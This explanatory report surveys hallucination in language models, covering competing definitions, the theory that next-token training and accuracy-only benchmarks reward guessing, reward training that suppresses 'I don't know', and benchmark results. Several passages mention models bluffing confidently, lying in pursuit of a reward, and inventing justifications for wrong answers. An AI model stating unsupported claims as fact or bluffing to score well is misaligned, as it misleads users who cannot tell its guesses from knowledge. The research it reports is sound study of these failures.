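# Hallucination in language models, and in models that grade technical reasoning

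## What does "hallucination" mean when it is said of a language model?

"Hallucination" usually means that a large language model, a computer program that produces text, has stated something as fact without good grounds. For example, it might cite a court case that never took place, or say that sales rose when summarising an article that reports they fell. Researchers disagree about exactly what the word covers. Some apply it to every false statement, some only to statements that depart from a given document, and some also to true statements that the model had nothing to support. Readers therefore need to know what the researchers counted before they can interpret a reported hallucination rate.

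### How a language model produces text

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, write the probability of a whole response y to an input x as a product over its tokens:

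p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Each factor in the product is the probability of one token given the input and every token before it. Tokens are drawn at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. No factor measures whether the text is true, although training can make true sentences more probable than false ones.

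The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Later they train it with rewards. The model produces answers, people or programs score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and they produce it token by token, like the rest of their output.

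A language model can also grade answers. It is given a question, an answer and perhaps a reference solution, and it writes a verdict, often with reasons. Agnimo and colleagues, for example, had a 70-billion-parameter model judge whether smaller models' short answers matched the reference answers. A grader can hallucinate too, because it generates its verdict and reasons by the same token-by-token process that models use to answer questions.

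### Where the word came from

In computer vision, "hallucination" first referred to something users wanted. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces this use to work by Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade on sharpening images, where a program "hallucinates" plausible detail that a blurred picture lacks. Vision researchers later used the word for a fault, when captioning and object-detection systems reported objects that were not in the picture.

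Researchers in machine translation adopted the word in its bad sense after noticing that a small change to an input sentence could make a system produce a fluent but unrelated translation. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) keeps to this narrow meaning. It treats a hallucination as an extreme translation failure in which the content is detached from the source text, so a wrong tense or a mistranslated noun would not qualify. It describes such failures as rare when the input is clean.

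Work on summaries used a much broader definition. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained any span of words that the article did not support. They took 500 BBC news articles, each with four machine-written one-sentence summaries and one by a journalist, and had three trained annotators mark the unsupported spans in every summary. More than 70% of the summaries had at least one. Translation leaves a system less room to invent than summarising does, which may explain part of the difference between "rare" in translation and 70% in summaries. The broader definition surely explains the rest, since a single unsupported word was enough to count a summary as hallucinated.

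When chatbots began answering questions without a source document, the word "hallucination" spread to false statements in general. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) remark in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that it now covers a vast array of failures. The programmer Simon Willison has noted on his blog that people often misapply it to any mistake a model makes.

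### True to the source, true to the world

Two pairs of terms from the summarisation work are still standard. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In an example from Ji and colleagues, an article reports that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary says 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the source neither supports nor refutes. The same article says that trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun but not where, and a summary adds that China has started such trials.

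The other pair of terms is faithfulness, which means agreement with the given source, and factuality, which means agreement with the world. An output can easily have one without the other. One article in the study by Maynez and colleagues described how Zac Goldsmith won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but never gave the year of the election. One system's summary correctly gave the year as 2016, which could only have come from the system's training, so the year is factual but unfaithful. The journalist's own summary also included the year. The rest of the system's sentence wrongly named the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and said he was running for Labour.

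Whether anyone should object to the year depends on taste and purpose. Maynez and colleagues thought background knowledge was acceptable when it was correct and improved the summary. But over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they found were wrong. Their systems dated from 2020 and were far weaker than today's, so that figure is weak evidence of how often a current model's additions are wrong.

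When a chatbot answers from memory, there is no source text against which to define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, proposes using the training data instead. It defines an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data and an intrinsic one as output inconsistent with the prompt, and it treats factuality as a separate matter. In one example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By late 2024 that is false, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another, a model receives a document which states that the 2024 games took place in Cape Town, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. *HalluLens* counts the answer "Paris" as a hallucination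 because it contradicts the document, even though the games did take place in Paris.

The proposal distinguishes a model that is out of date from one that makes things up, and the two problems need different fixes. But under the rule of Bang and colleagues, a statement is not a hallucination if anything in the training data supports it, so a popular misconception or a botched proof copied from a web forum would not count as one. Outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, so the HalluLens tests use Wikipedia as a stand-in. The rule also reverses some older judgements. Ji and colleagues class it as hallucination when a model recites a private phone number from its training text, because the number does not appear in the prompt. Under the rule of Bang and colleagues, it would not be a hallucination, because the number is in the training data.

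### A definition with a stated reference world

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, argue that all these definitions share one structure and differ in how they fill it in. Their version has five parts:

- a reference world W, which fixes what is true for the task; formally it consists of possible states, possible histories of interaction, and rules for which combinations are allowed, and in practice it may be a document, a database, a game or a running program;
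- a view V, the part of W that bears on the input and that the model can see;
- a conflict policy P, which settles which source prevails when two disagree;
- a set C(y) of the separate claims that an output y makes;
- a truth function T, which gives each claim c the value true, false or unknown.

A language model's output is a hallucination if and only if it contains at least one claim that is false given the input.

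One of their worked examples is an article about a company, TechCorp, that reported quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion when analysts expected $2.3 billion. The model's summary gives the correct revenue but says that the company beat expectations and that the chief executive praised a strong performance. The article is the reference world, the model can see all of it, and outside knowledge may not override it. Judged against the article, the revenue claim is true and the other two are false, so the summary contains hallucinations. In a second example, the model has no document and names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The model's view is empty, but the reference world still contains the fact that Jon Fosse won.

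Whether a reply counts as a hallucination depends largely on the conflict policy. Suppose a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the policy puts the prompt first, because it contradicts the prompt, but it is correct if the policy puts the real world first. Liu and colleagues suggest that a researcher on summaries would tend to call the reply a hallucination and a researcher on general question answering would tend to call it correct, so two groups can score the same sentence differently without noticing that they disagree.

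Only a false claim counts as a hallucination under this rule, but other definitions are broader. A large survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), describes hallucination as unfaithful information that is not fully grounded or verifiable. Liu and colleagues give an example that shows the difference. A user asks for the capital of Freedonia, the invented country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. The system retrieves an encyclopedia entry which states that Freedonia is fictional and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that the country has two million people. The claim about the capital is false. The claim about the population gets the value "unknown", because no document settles how many people live in Freedonia. If the model had stated only the population, its answer would be a hallucination under the survey's definition but not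 under the first.

If unknown claims do not count as hallucinations, a model is not penalised for adding a true fact that the source omits, such as the year of the London election, and a computer can often assign the labels without human judgement. But a model that invented only uncheckable details would then never count as hallucinating, and its readers could not tell those details from the accurate ones.

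How much this matters depends on whether the reference world is complete. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a model operating a web browser outputs a statement that it will press the Submit button on a page whose only buttons read "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The page's code lists every button, so the claim that there is a Submit button is false rather than unknown. A written proof is partly similar. A reader can tell from the page whether line 7 divides by x, but may not be able to tell whether the lemma cited there appears in some textbook.

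Liu and colleagues concede that the scheme still requires judgement. Someone has to divide a paragraph into claims and choose which source prevails, and nobody has a complete reference world for open questions. They demand that researchers write these choices down.

### Guesses, lies and bad plans

If hallucination requires a claim, answering "I don't know" is abstention rather than hallucination. Some formal work counts it as hallucination anyway. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) presents a definition from an earlier theoretical paper in which every question s has a single correct output f(s), and a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f(s) for some question. Taken literally, this makes an honest admission of ignorance as much a hallucination as an invented date. The definition is convenient for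 proving theorems but too coarse for classifying actual answers.

A guess that the model labels as a guess should be classed with abstention rather than hallucination, and researchers agree on this more than their published work suggests. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported doing this in their own work. The practical argument for separating them is that a false claim stated without a hedge gives readers no warning to check it.

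The way Kim and colleagues separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty has a flaw. They label a question by asking it many times, in different wordings and under different instructions. If the model never gets it right but expresses uncertainty at least once, they label the question "expressed uncertainty" rather than hallucination. When they added one instruction that invited the model to admit ignorance, the share of wrongly answered questions with that label rose from 2% to 32%. But a model can answer the original question with a confident falsehood, hedge only on the ninth rewording, and still have the question labeled "expressed uncertainty". The label describes how a model handles a question overall, so judging a single statement requires looking at how that statement was worded.

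Liu and colleagues would not treat "X is likely true" as equivalent to "X is true". They exclude the hedged claim from their definition unless the model gives something testable, such as a 70% probability.

Lying is harder to separate from hallucination because it depends on more than the text. A liar has the truth available and states something else for some purpose. Farquhar and colleagues exclude cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. Liu and colleagues exclude what they call incentive errors, where training has pushed a model to sound confident although it may register its own uncertainty. But their formal rule examines only the claims in the output, so a bluff that contains a false claim still counts as a hallucination, just as an honest mistake would. Telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as the model's internal activity or its answers when nothing is at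 stake. Most studies of hallucination have only the text, so they presumably count some lies as hallucinations.

Planning failures are easier to distinguish from hallucinations. A browsing model that reports a Submit button where there is none has made a false claim about the page. If it reads the page correctly but presses Cancel on a purchase the user wanted, it has made a bad choice, though everything it stated may be true.

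### The quarrel over the word

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. Ji and colleagues defend using the word for language models because the text seems to be based on something real, just as a hallucination seems real to the patient, and neither is easy to recognise as false. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a language model has no sensory experience that could go wrong, and that the word implies a conscious perceiver. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for filling gaps in memory with invented detail, without intending to deceive or knowing that the detail is wrong. The drawbacks they list are that fewer people understand this word and that it is less vivid.

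*Confabulation* (2024) adds that the term is kinder to people with mental illness, but grants that it too is an analogy borrowed from psychiatry. The term also suggests a likeness to human memory that may not hold. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* says that patients and models behave alike in that both fill gaps coherently, but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different.

A more serious problem with "confabulation" is that researchers have given it incompatible technical meanings, even in two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal of Oxford. Farquhar and colleagues reserve it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib under identical instructions sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.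 Kim and colleagues use the word for errors that persist under every rewording and every setting they tried. They would call the sotorasib error a "semantic illusion", since the model can produce the right answer. A misconception that a model absorbed in training and repeats every time is therefore a confabulation only under Kim and colleagues' definition.

"Bullshit" here has the meaning the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave it in his essay on the subject. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes him as saying that a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them, whereas a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to and need not say anything false. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this to chatbots in 2024, arguing that the programs produce text that looks like an attempt at truth but have no concern for truth. *A Primer on Large Language Models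 and their Limitations* (2024) agrees and adds that the same process produces true and false outputs, so "hallucination" is a subjective judgment that a human makes afterwards.

The point about the process is correct, and it usefully corrects the idea that a model switches into a special faulty mode. But the conclusion about subjectivity does not follow. In an example from Liu and colleagues, whether White can capture the black queen in one move depends on the board and the rules of chess, and a short program can check it, whatever produced the sentence. "Bullshit" is also a problematic term, because Frankfurt's bullshitter hides his real purpose, and it is far from clear that a language model has a purpose to hide. The word also covers a model's true statements as well as its false ones, so anyone discussing only the false ones needs another word.

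In the article *Are We Tripping?*, Anna Mills, a writing instructor, and Nate Angell propose the term "mirage". Healthy people see mirages under the right physical conditions, much as a model produces false outputs in its ordinary operation. On a podcast by information labs, Angell defended having a separate word for incorrect outputs instead of grouping them with everything else a model produces. "Mirage" describes the experience of a reader who is deceived better than it describes the relation between a sentence and its evidence, which researchers have to measure. None of the definitions above uses the term.

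"Fabrication" may have the most support among researchers. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of those asked preferred it. But to many people, the word implies intent. Farquhar and colleagues keep "hallucination" because they think its wide adoption shows that it refers to something important, and Liu and colleagues think it is too entrenched to replace. Keeping "hallucination" seems right, provided it is defined.

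### The meaning used from here on

From here on, a hallucination is a claim presented as fact without support from its grounds, meaning whatever the claim is supposed to rest on. Depending on the task, the grounds may be a source text, a piece of submitted work, a record of actions, established facts or a valid derivation. Agnimo and colleagues use the term similarly, for statements without support in the evidence the model is expected to rely on.

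The definition follows Liu and colleagues in requiring that the grounds be named before anything is counted, but it differs from theirs by counting unknown claims that the model states flatly, such as a population figure for Freedonia. A true statement can also count, for example when a solution reaches the right number through a step that does not follow. Abstentions and labelled guesses do not count, nor do bad plans if the model describes its situation correctly. Lies are treated separately when there is evidence that the model had the truth available, though such evidence is uncommon.

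When a model grades technical work, the grounds for its claims are the submitted work and the mathematics or science behind it. If the grader reports a sign error in line 4 and line 4 has none, the report is a hallucination, even if the solution fails for some other reason and deserves a low mark.

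## Why do language models hallucinate?

Two causes account for much of the hallucination in language models. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text containing many facts that can't be inferred from others, such as birthdays, and it then produces similar statements about people it has never read about. After pretraining, most of the tests developers use to compare models give a wrong guess the same score as "I don't know", so guessing is the better strategy. The way the software picks each token also adds errors.

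*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, gives the most developed account of both causes. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. *Nature* published the argument, with an added experiment, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

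### Why error-free training text still leads to errors

A model can avoid errors completely by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by reciting sentences from an error-free training text. To prove that training causes errors, one therefore has to specify how ordinary models differ from such models. Kalai and colleagues prove that an ordinarily trained model that is bad at telling valid text from invalid text must also be bad at generating valid text.

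The proof uses these symbols:

- X is a finite set of plausible texts. It consists of the valid texts V, which include "I don't know", and the errors E. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- p(x) is the probability of text x in the training data. By assumption the training data contain no errors, so p(E) = 0. Real training data contain many, which should push error rates higher.
- p̂(x) is the probability that the trained model generates x.
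- err = p̂(E) is the probability that the model generates an error.

The second task is a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the training data, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E. Any language model can take this test without further training. The examiner looks up the probability p̂(x) that the model gives to an item, labels the item valid if the probability is above 1/|E|, and labels it an error otherwise. The share of items that get the wrong label is err_iiv. For every model,

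err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. In words, δ is the difference between how often the model generates texts from T and how often they occur in the training data.

The proof adds up the two ways the labels can be wrong. Some errors have a probability above 1/|E|, so they get the label "valid". Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so these errors add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

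The model gives some valid texts a probability of 1/|E| or less, so they get the label "error". Training data make up half of the test, so doubling these texts' share of the test gives the share of training data outside T. The share of the model's output outside T must be within δ of this. There are at most |V| valid texts in that output, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they account for at most |V|/|E| and the rest must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

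As an example of the bound, suppose a person's birthday never appeared in training, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Leaving "I don't know" aside, there is one valid text and 364 errors. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so every date is labeled an error, including the right one. That makes err_iiv 1/2. T is empty, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both are about 99.7%.

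The bound does not constrain the error rate of a model that always answers "I don't know", because that model's δ is large. Suppose the training data give the date 80% of the time and "I don't know" the other 20%. "I don't know" makes up 100% of the model's output and 20% of the training data, so δ is 0.8. The right-hand side of the bound then falls just below zero, so any error rate satisfies it.

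The argument therefore depends on δ being small, which is a weak form of what statisticians call calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over the training data. If we multiply the probability of every text in T by a number s and rescale all the probabilities to sum to one, this average changes with s at a rate whose size at s = 1 is exactly δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s would lower the average, so training has not finished. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

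The theorem thus applies to pretrained models, before developers turn them into chatbots. It holds for any method that fits a model to a distribution of text, not only for predicting one word at a time. A second version, for questions and answers, replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

### Facts that the training data state once

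The bound has a sharper form for facts that follow no pattern. In this version each question c has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers, and no answer gives any information about another. The training data consist of N questions with responses, each of which is either the correct answer or "I don't know". Let sr, the singleton rate, be the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, any training method yields a model for which

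err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With a billion training examples, a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per birthday, the two middle terms are about half a percentage point each. The model then errs at least 19% of the time, less δ. The bound is nearly the best possible, because they also describe a calibrated method that would err about 20% of the time on the same data. With only 10,000 examples the third term alone is about 90%, and the bound is useless.

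The singleton rate matters because of an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of every 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species that she has recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in training indicates how often users will ask about facts that never appeared there. Even a model that remembered every birthday from every obituary could err at this rate, because its errors would concern people whose obituaries were not in the data. The theorem therefore does not claim that models forget whatever they have read once. The model also could not abstain on all those questions and stay calibrated, because it would then answer "I don't know" more often than that response appears in the training data.

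Models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, and capitals occur many times in any large body of text. References to books and articles fit this pattern less well, because most titles also occur repeatedly as authors publicise their work, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They also cite follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the link between the singleton rate, calibration and hallucination.

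### Rules that recur, and arguments that still fail

The result about facts that appear only once in the training data, such as some birthdays, gives no reason to expect errors in algebra or logic. Rules used in derivations, such as the product rule of calculus, appear on thousands of textbook pages, and a model that has learned the product rule can differentiate a function that appears nowhere in its training data.

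The general bound still applies, since it assumes nothing about arbitrary facts. If a pretrained model's probabilities do not separate valid arguments from invalid ones, err_iiv is high, and the model will produce invalid arguments even if every rule it needed appeared in the training data a thousand times. Kalai and colleagues call this the problem of a poor model. Their simplest example is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only the words "out of". It cannot favour "her mind" in one and "his mind" in the other, so it must be wrong at least half the time.

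Counting letters is a more recent case. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 all ten times it was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of the letters are not separate in its input. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter, which turned a problem it represented badly into a series of easy ones, and reached the right answer, 1.

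Nobody seems to have measured err_iiv for proofs. The bound also assumes that plausible invalid proofs far outnumber valid ones, which is likely because an error can be introduced at any line of a valid proof. The "classifier" in the theorem is a threshold on the model's own probabilities, whereas a grader writes a verdict when prompted. A model could be better or worse at grading proofs than its probabilities suggest, so the theorem does not predict how often a grader will be wrong.

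Kalai and colleagues list three other sources of error. Some problems are too hard to compute, such as decrypting a message without the key. Some questions differ greatly from the training data. Their example is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in training text and that some models may get wrong. Models also repeat mistakes in their training data, which for mathematics would include wrong solutions posted online.

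### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Developers try to remove false statements after pretraining, and have had some success with conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Confident guessing has proved harder to remove, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the way tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A random guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero, so even a poor guess does better on average than admitting uncertainty.

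They examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a ten-point scale. An unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a bluff may score higher than "I don't know" there too.

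Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model gives a wrong answer rather than no answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6%, wrong on 76.8% and gave no answer to 2.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8% and gave no answer to 63.2%. So o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, even though it made nearly four times as many errors.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L, and let c be the probability that the model's answer is correct. The expected score for answering is

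c × 1 − (1 − c) × L

If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses L points and abstaining scores 0, a model with confidence c averages c − (1 − c)L points by answering. This is above zero exactly when c > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, an examiner sets L = t/(1 − t), which makes L/(1 + L) equal to t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, a misprint.) At 80% confidence, answering averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it averages 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, and at t = 0 there is no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy. Giving a fraction t of a point for abstaining and nothing for errors creates the same incentive.

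Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school examinations. Kalai and colleagues add that examiners should state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes, and should do this in well-known benchmarks instead of creating another hallucination test that few people look at.

### An experiment with stated penalties

Their experiment tests whether a developer who cares about scores would adopt a method that reduces hallucination. With this method, the model answers a question twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it says "I don't know". They tried this on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four then-leading models. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the method and then with it.

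| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, no rule stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

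The method cut errors for all four models, but it also cut accuracy (first column), so a developer who watched only accuracy would reject it. When the rule was stated, the method improved every score. Stating the rule also helped by itself. With a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the method. They would have done better by never answering, so they were badly overconfident even when told the penalty for an error.

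The gain of one or two points in the third column comes from a second attempt, not from greater honesty. Errors carry no penalty there, so abstaining is pointless, and the experimenters instead had the model choose the better of its two answers. The experiment shows what the tests reward. No one trained a model on the new scores, so the idea that models would hallucinate less if developers optimised for different tests remains a reasonable guess. Kalai and colleagues also concede that ordinary users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so good behaviour under a stated rule may not carry over to everyday questions.

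### Training that removes "I don't know"

More direct evidence that rewards matter comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, but all the problems had answers, so that reply always earned 0.

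The researchers then tested the models on problems without answers. One was based on a standard exercise in which someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The unanswerable version leaves out that the numbers start at 1. After ordinary training, a model assumed without basis that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

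After training, all four models declined to answer less often on all three sets of unanswerable questions. On one set of word problems, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the questions before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or fewer after training.

Most of the damage disappeared when the researchers replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B declined 81% of the word problems, up from 1%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%. Accuracy on ordinary problems usually fell by up to five percentage points, and by as much as ten on one small set of competition problems.

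Shi and colleagues found that refusals also rose on unanswerable factual questions, from 9% to 99% in one case. They conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge, but the tests don't establish this, because all the answerable questions were mathematical. A model that had learned to refuse almost any factual question would have got the same result. Shi and colleagues also checked a sample of the altered problems by hand and found about 13% faulty, for instance because they could still be solved. The evidence that refusals fell is stronger, and the scoring argument predicts that fall. The same concern applies to graders trained with rewards, since what they learn to report depends on what earns the reward.

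A language model may make up an answer when the internal activity that normally makes it decline is suppressed. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a circuit, or connected pattern of internal activity, in Claude 3.5 Haiku that leads the model to say it lacks the information to answer. This circuit is active by default. When a question mentions something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other activity suppresses the circuit and the model answers. For an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the circuit stayed active and the model declined. When the researchers artificially turned on the activity for familiar names, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

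The same thing can happen without interference. When a model recognises a name but knows little else about the person, the familiarity can suppress the refusal even though the model lacks the information to answer. Reinforcement learning might weaken the default circuit, which would connect this finding with the results on mathematics, but neither study tested that.

### How the choice of tokens adds errors

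Even a model that gives the right answer the highest probability can state a wrong one, because the software usually draws tokens at random. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the model is wrong 40% of the time. At 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so it is wrong 22% of the time. At 0, the software always takes the most likely token, which is the right one in this example.

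Low temperature therefore removes some of the arbitrary errors that change from run to run. But if the right token is the one with a probability of 0.3, lowering the temperature makes the model wrong more often. It is right 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 20% at 0.5, and never at 0, where it always picks the most likely token and so makes the same error every time.

Choosing the most likely token at each step can also miss the most likely answer. Suppose a model that has no information about a man's birthday gives "I don't know" a probability of 30% and divides the other 70% evenly among 365 sentences that begin "He was born on". No single date has a probability above 0.2%, so "I don't know" is by far the most likely answer. But the first token has a 70% chance of being "He" and a 30% chance of being "I", so the software picks "He". The model can then only finish the sentence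 with a date, which is almost certainly wrong.

The example also shows how a model becomes committed to an early mistake. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, and the software does not go back to change them. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Muru Zhang and colleagues asked models questions such as whether a given number is prime. The models tended to answer yes or no first and then justify it, sometimes by inventing factors for a prime number. When the researchers asked about such claims separately, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own mistakes and ChatGPT 67%. The models could often reject these claims, but they had already written the answer the claims were meant to support.

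Today's reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and they can write that an earlier step was wrong and start again. This should reduce hallucination, although an undetected mistake will still affect everything after it.

Randomness is not the main cause of hallucination. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, generally sets the temperature to 0 for models that don't write out their reasoning, and these models still give wrong answers when they could have abstained.

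### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several writers have argued that language models will always hallucinate. The best-known proof comes from the theoretical paper whose definition Cossio presents. Under that definition, a model hallucinates whenever its output differs from the single correct one. The proof lists all computable models and constructs a set of correct answers that differs from each model's output for at least one input, so no model on the list can match all the correct answers.

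Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3 + 8", say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. This is consistent with their own theorem, because such a program is poorly calibrated to ordinary text (its δ is large). OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer.

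The two sides mostly disagree about what counts as hallucination. If "I don't know" counts, hallucination is inevitable, because no finite system can answer everything. This report defines hallucination as asserting something without grounds, and the proof does not show that this is inevitable, so the reply is right.

The reply leaves open how much a model would have to give up to avoid errors. The database program never errs because it answers almost no questions. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work which finds that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce some valid text. Abstaining when uncertain also works only if the model's uncertainty predicts its errors well. The overconfidence in the SimpleQA experiment suggests that it often did not, and models sometimes make mistakes even about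 facts they know. In practice, then, models can be compared by how many correct answers they give for each wrong one, and the best models have improved on that measure.

### What current models do when they do not know

Artificial Analysis measures this with a benchmark of factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, has 3,000. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with abstentions counting as zero. Scores run from −100 to 100.

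According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11% and Command A+ with 14%.

Artificial Analysis calculates these rates by dividing the number of wrong answers by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 11% therefore means that it gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it did not get right, not 11% of all questions. The share of all questions answered wrongly is the rate multiplied by the share that the model did not get right.

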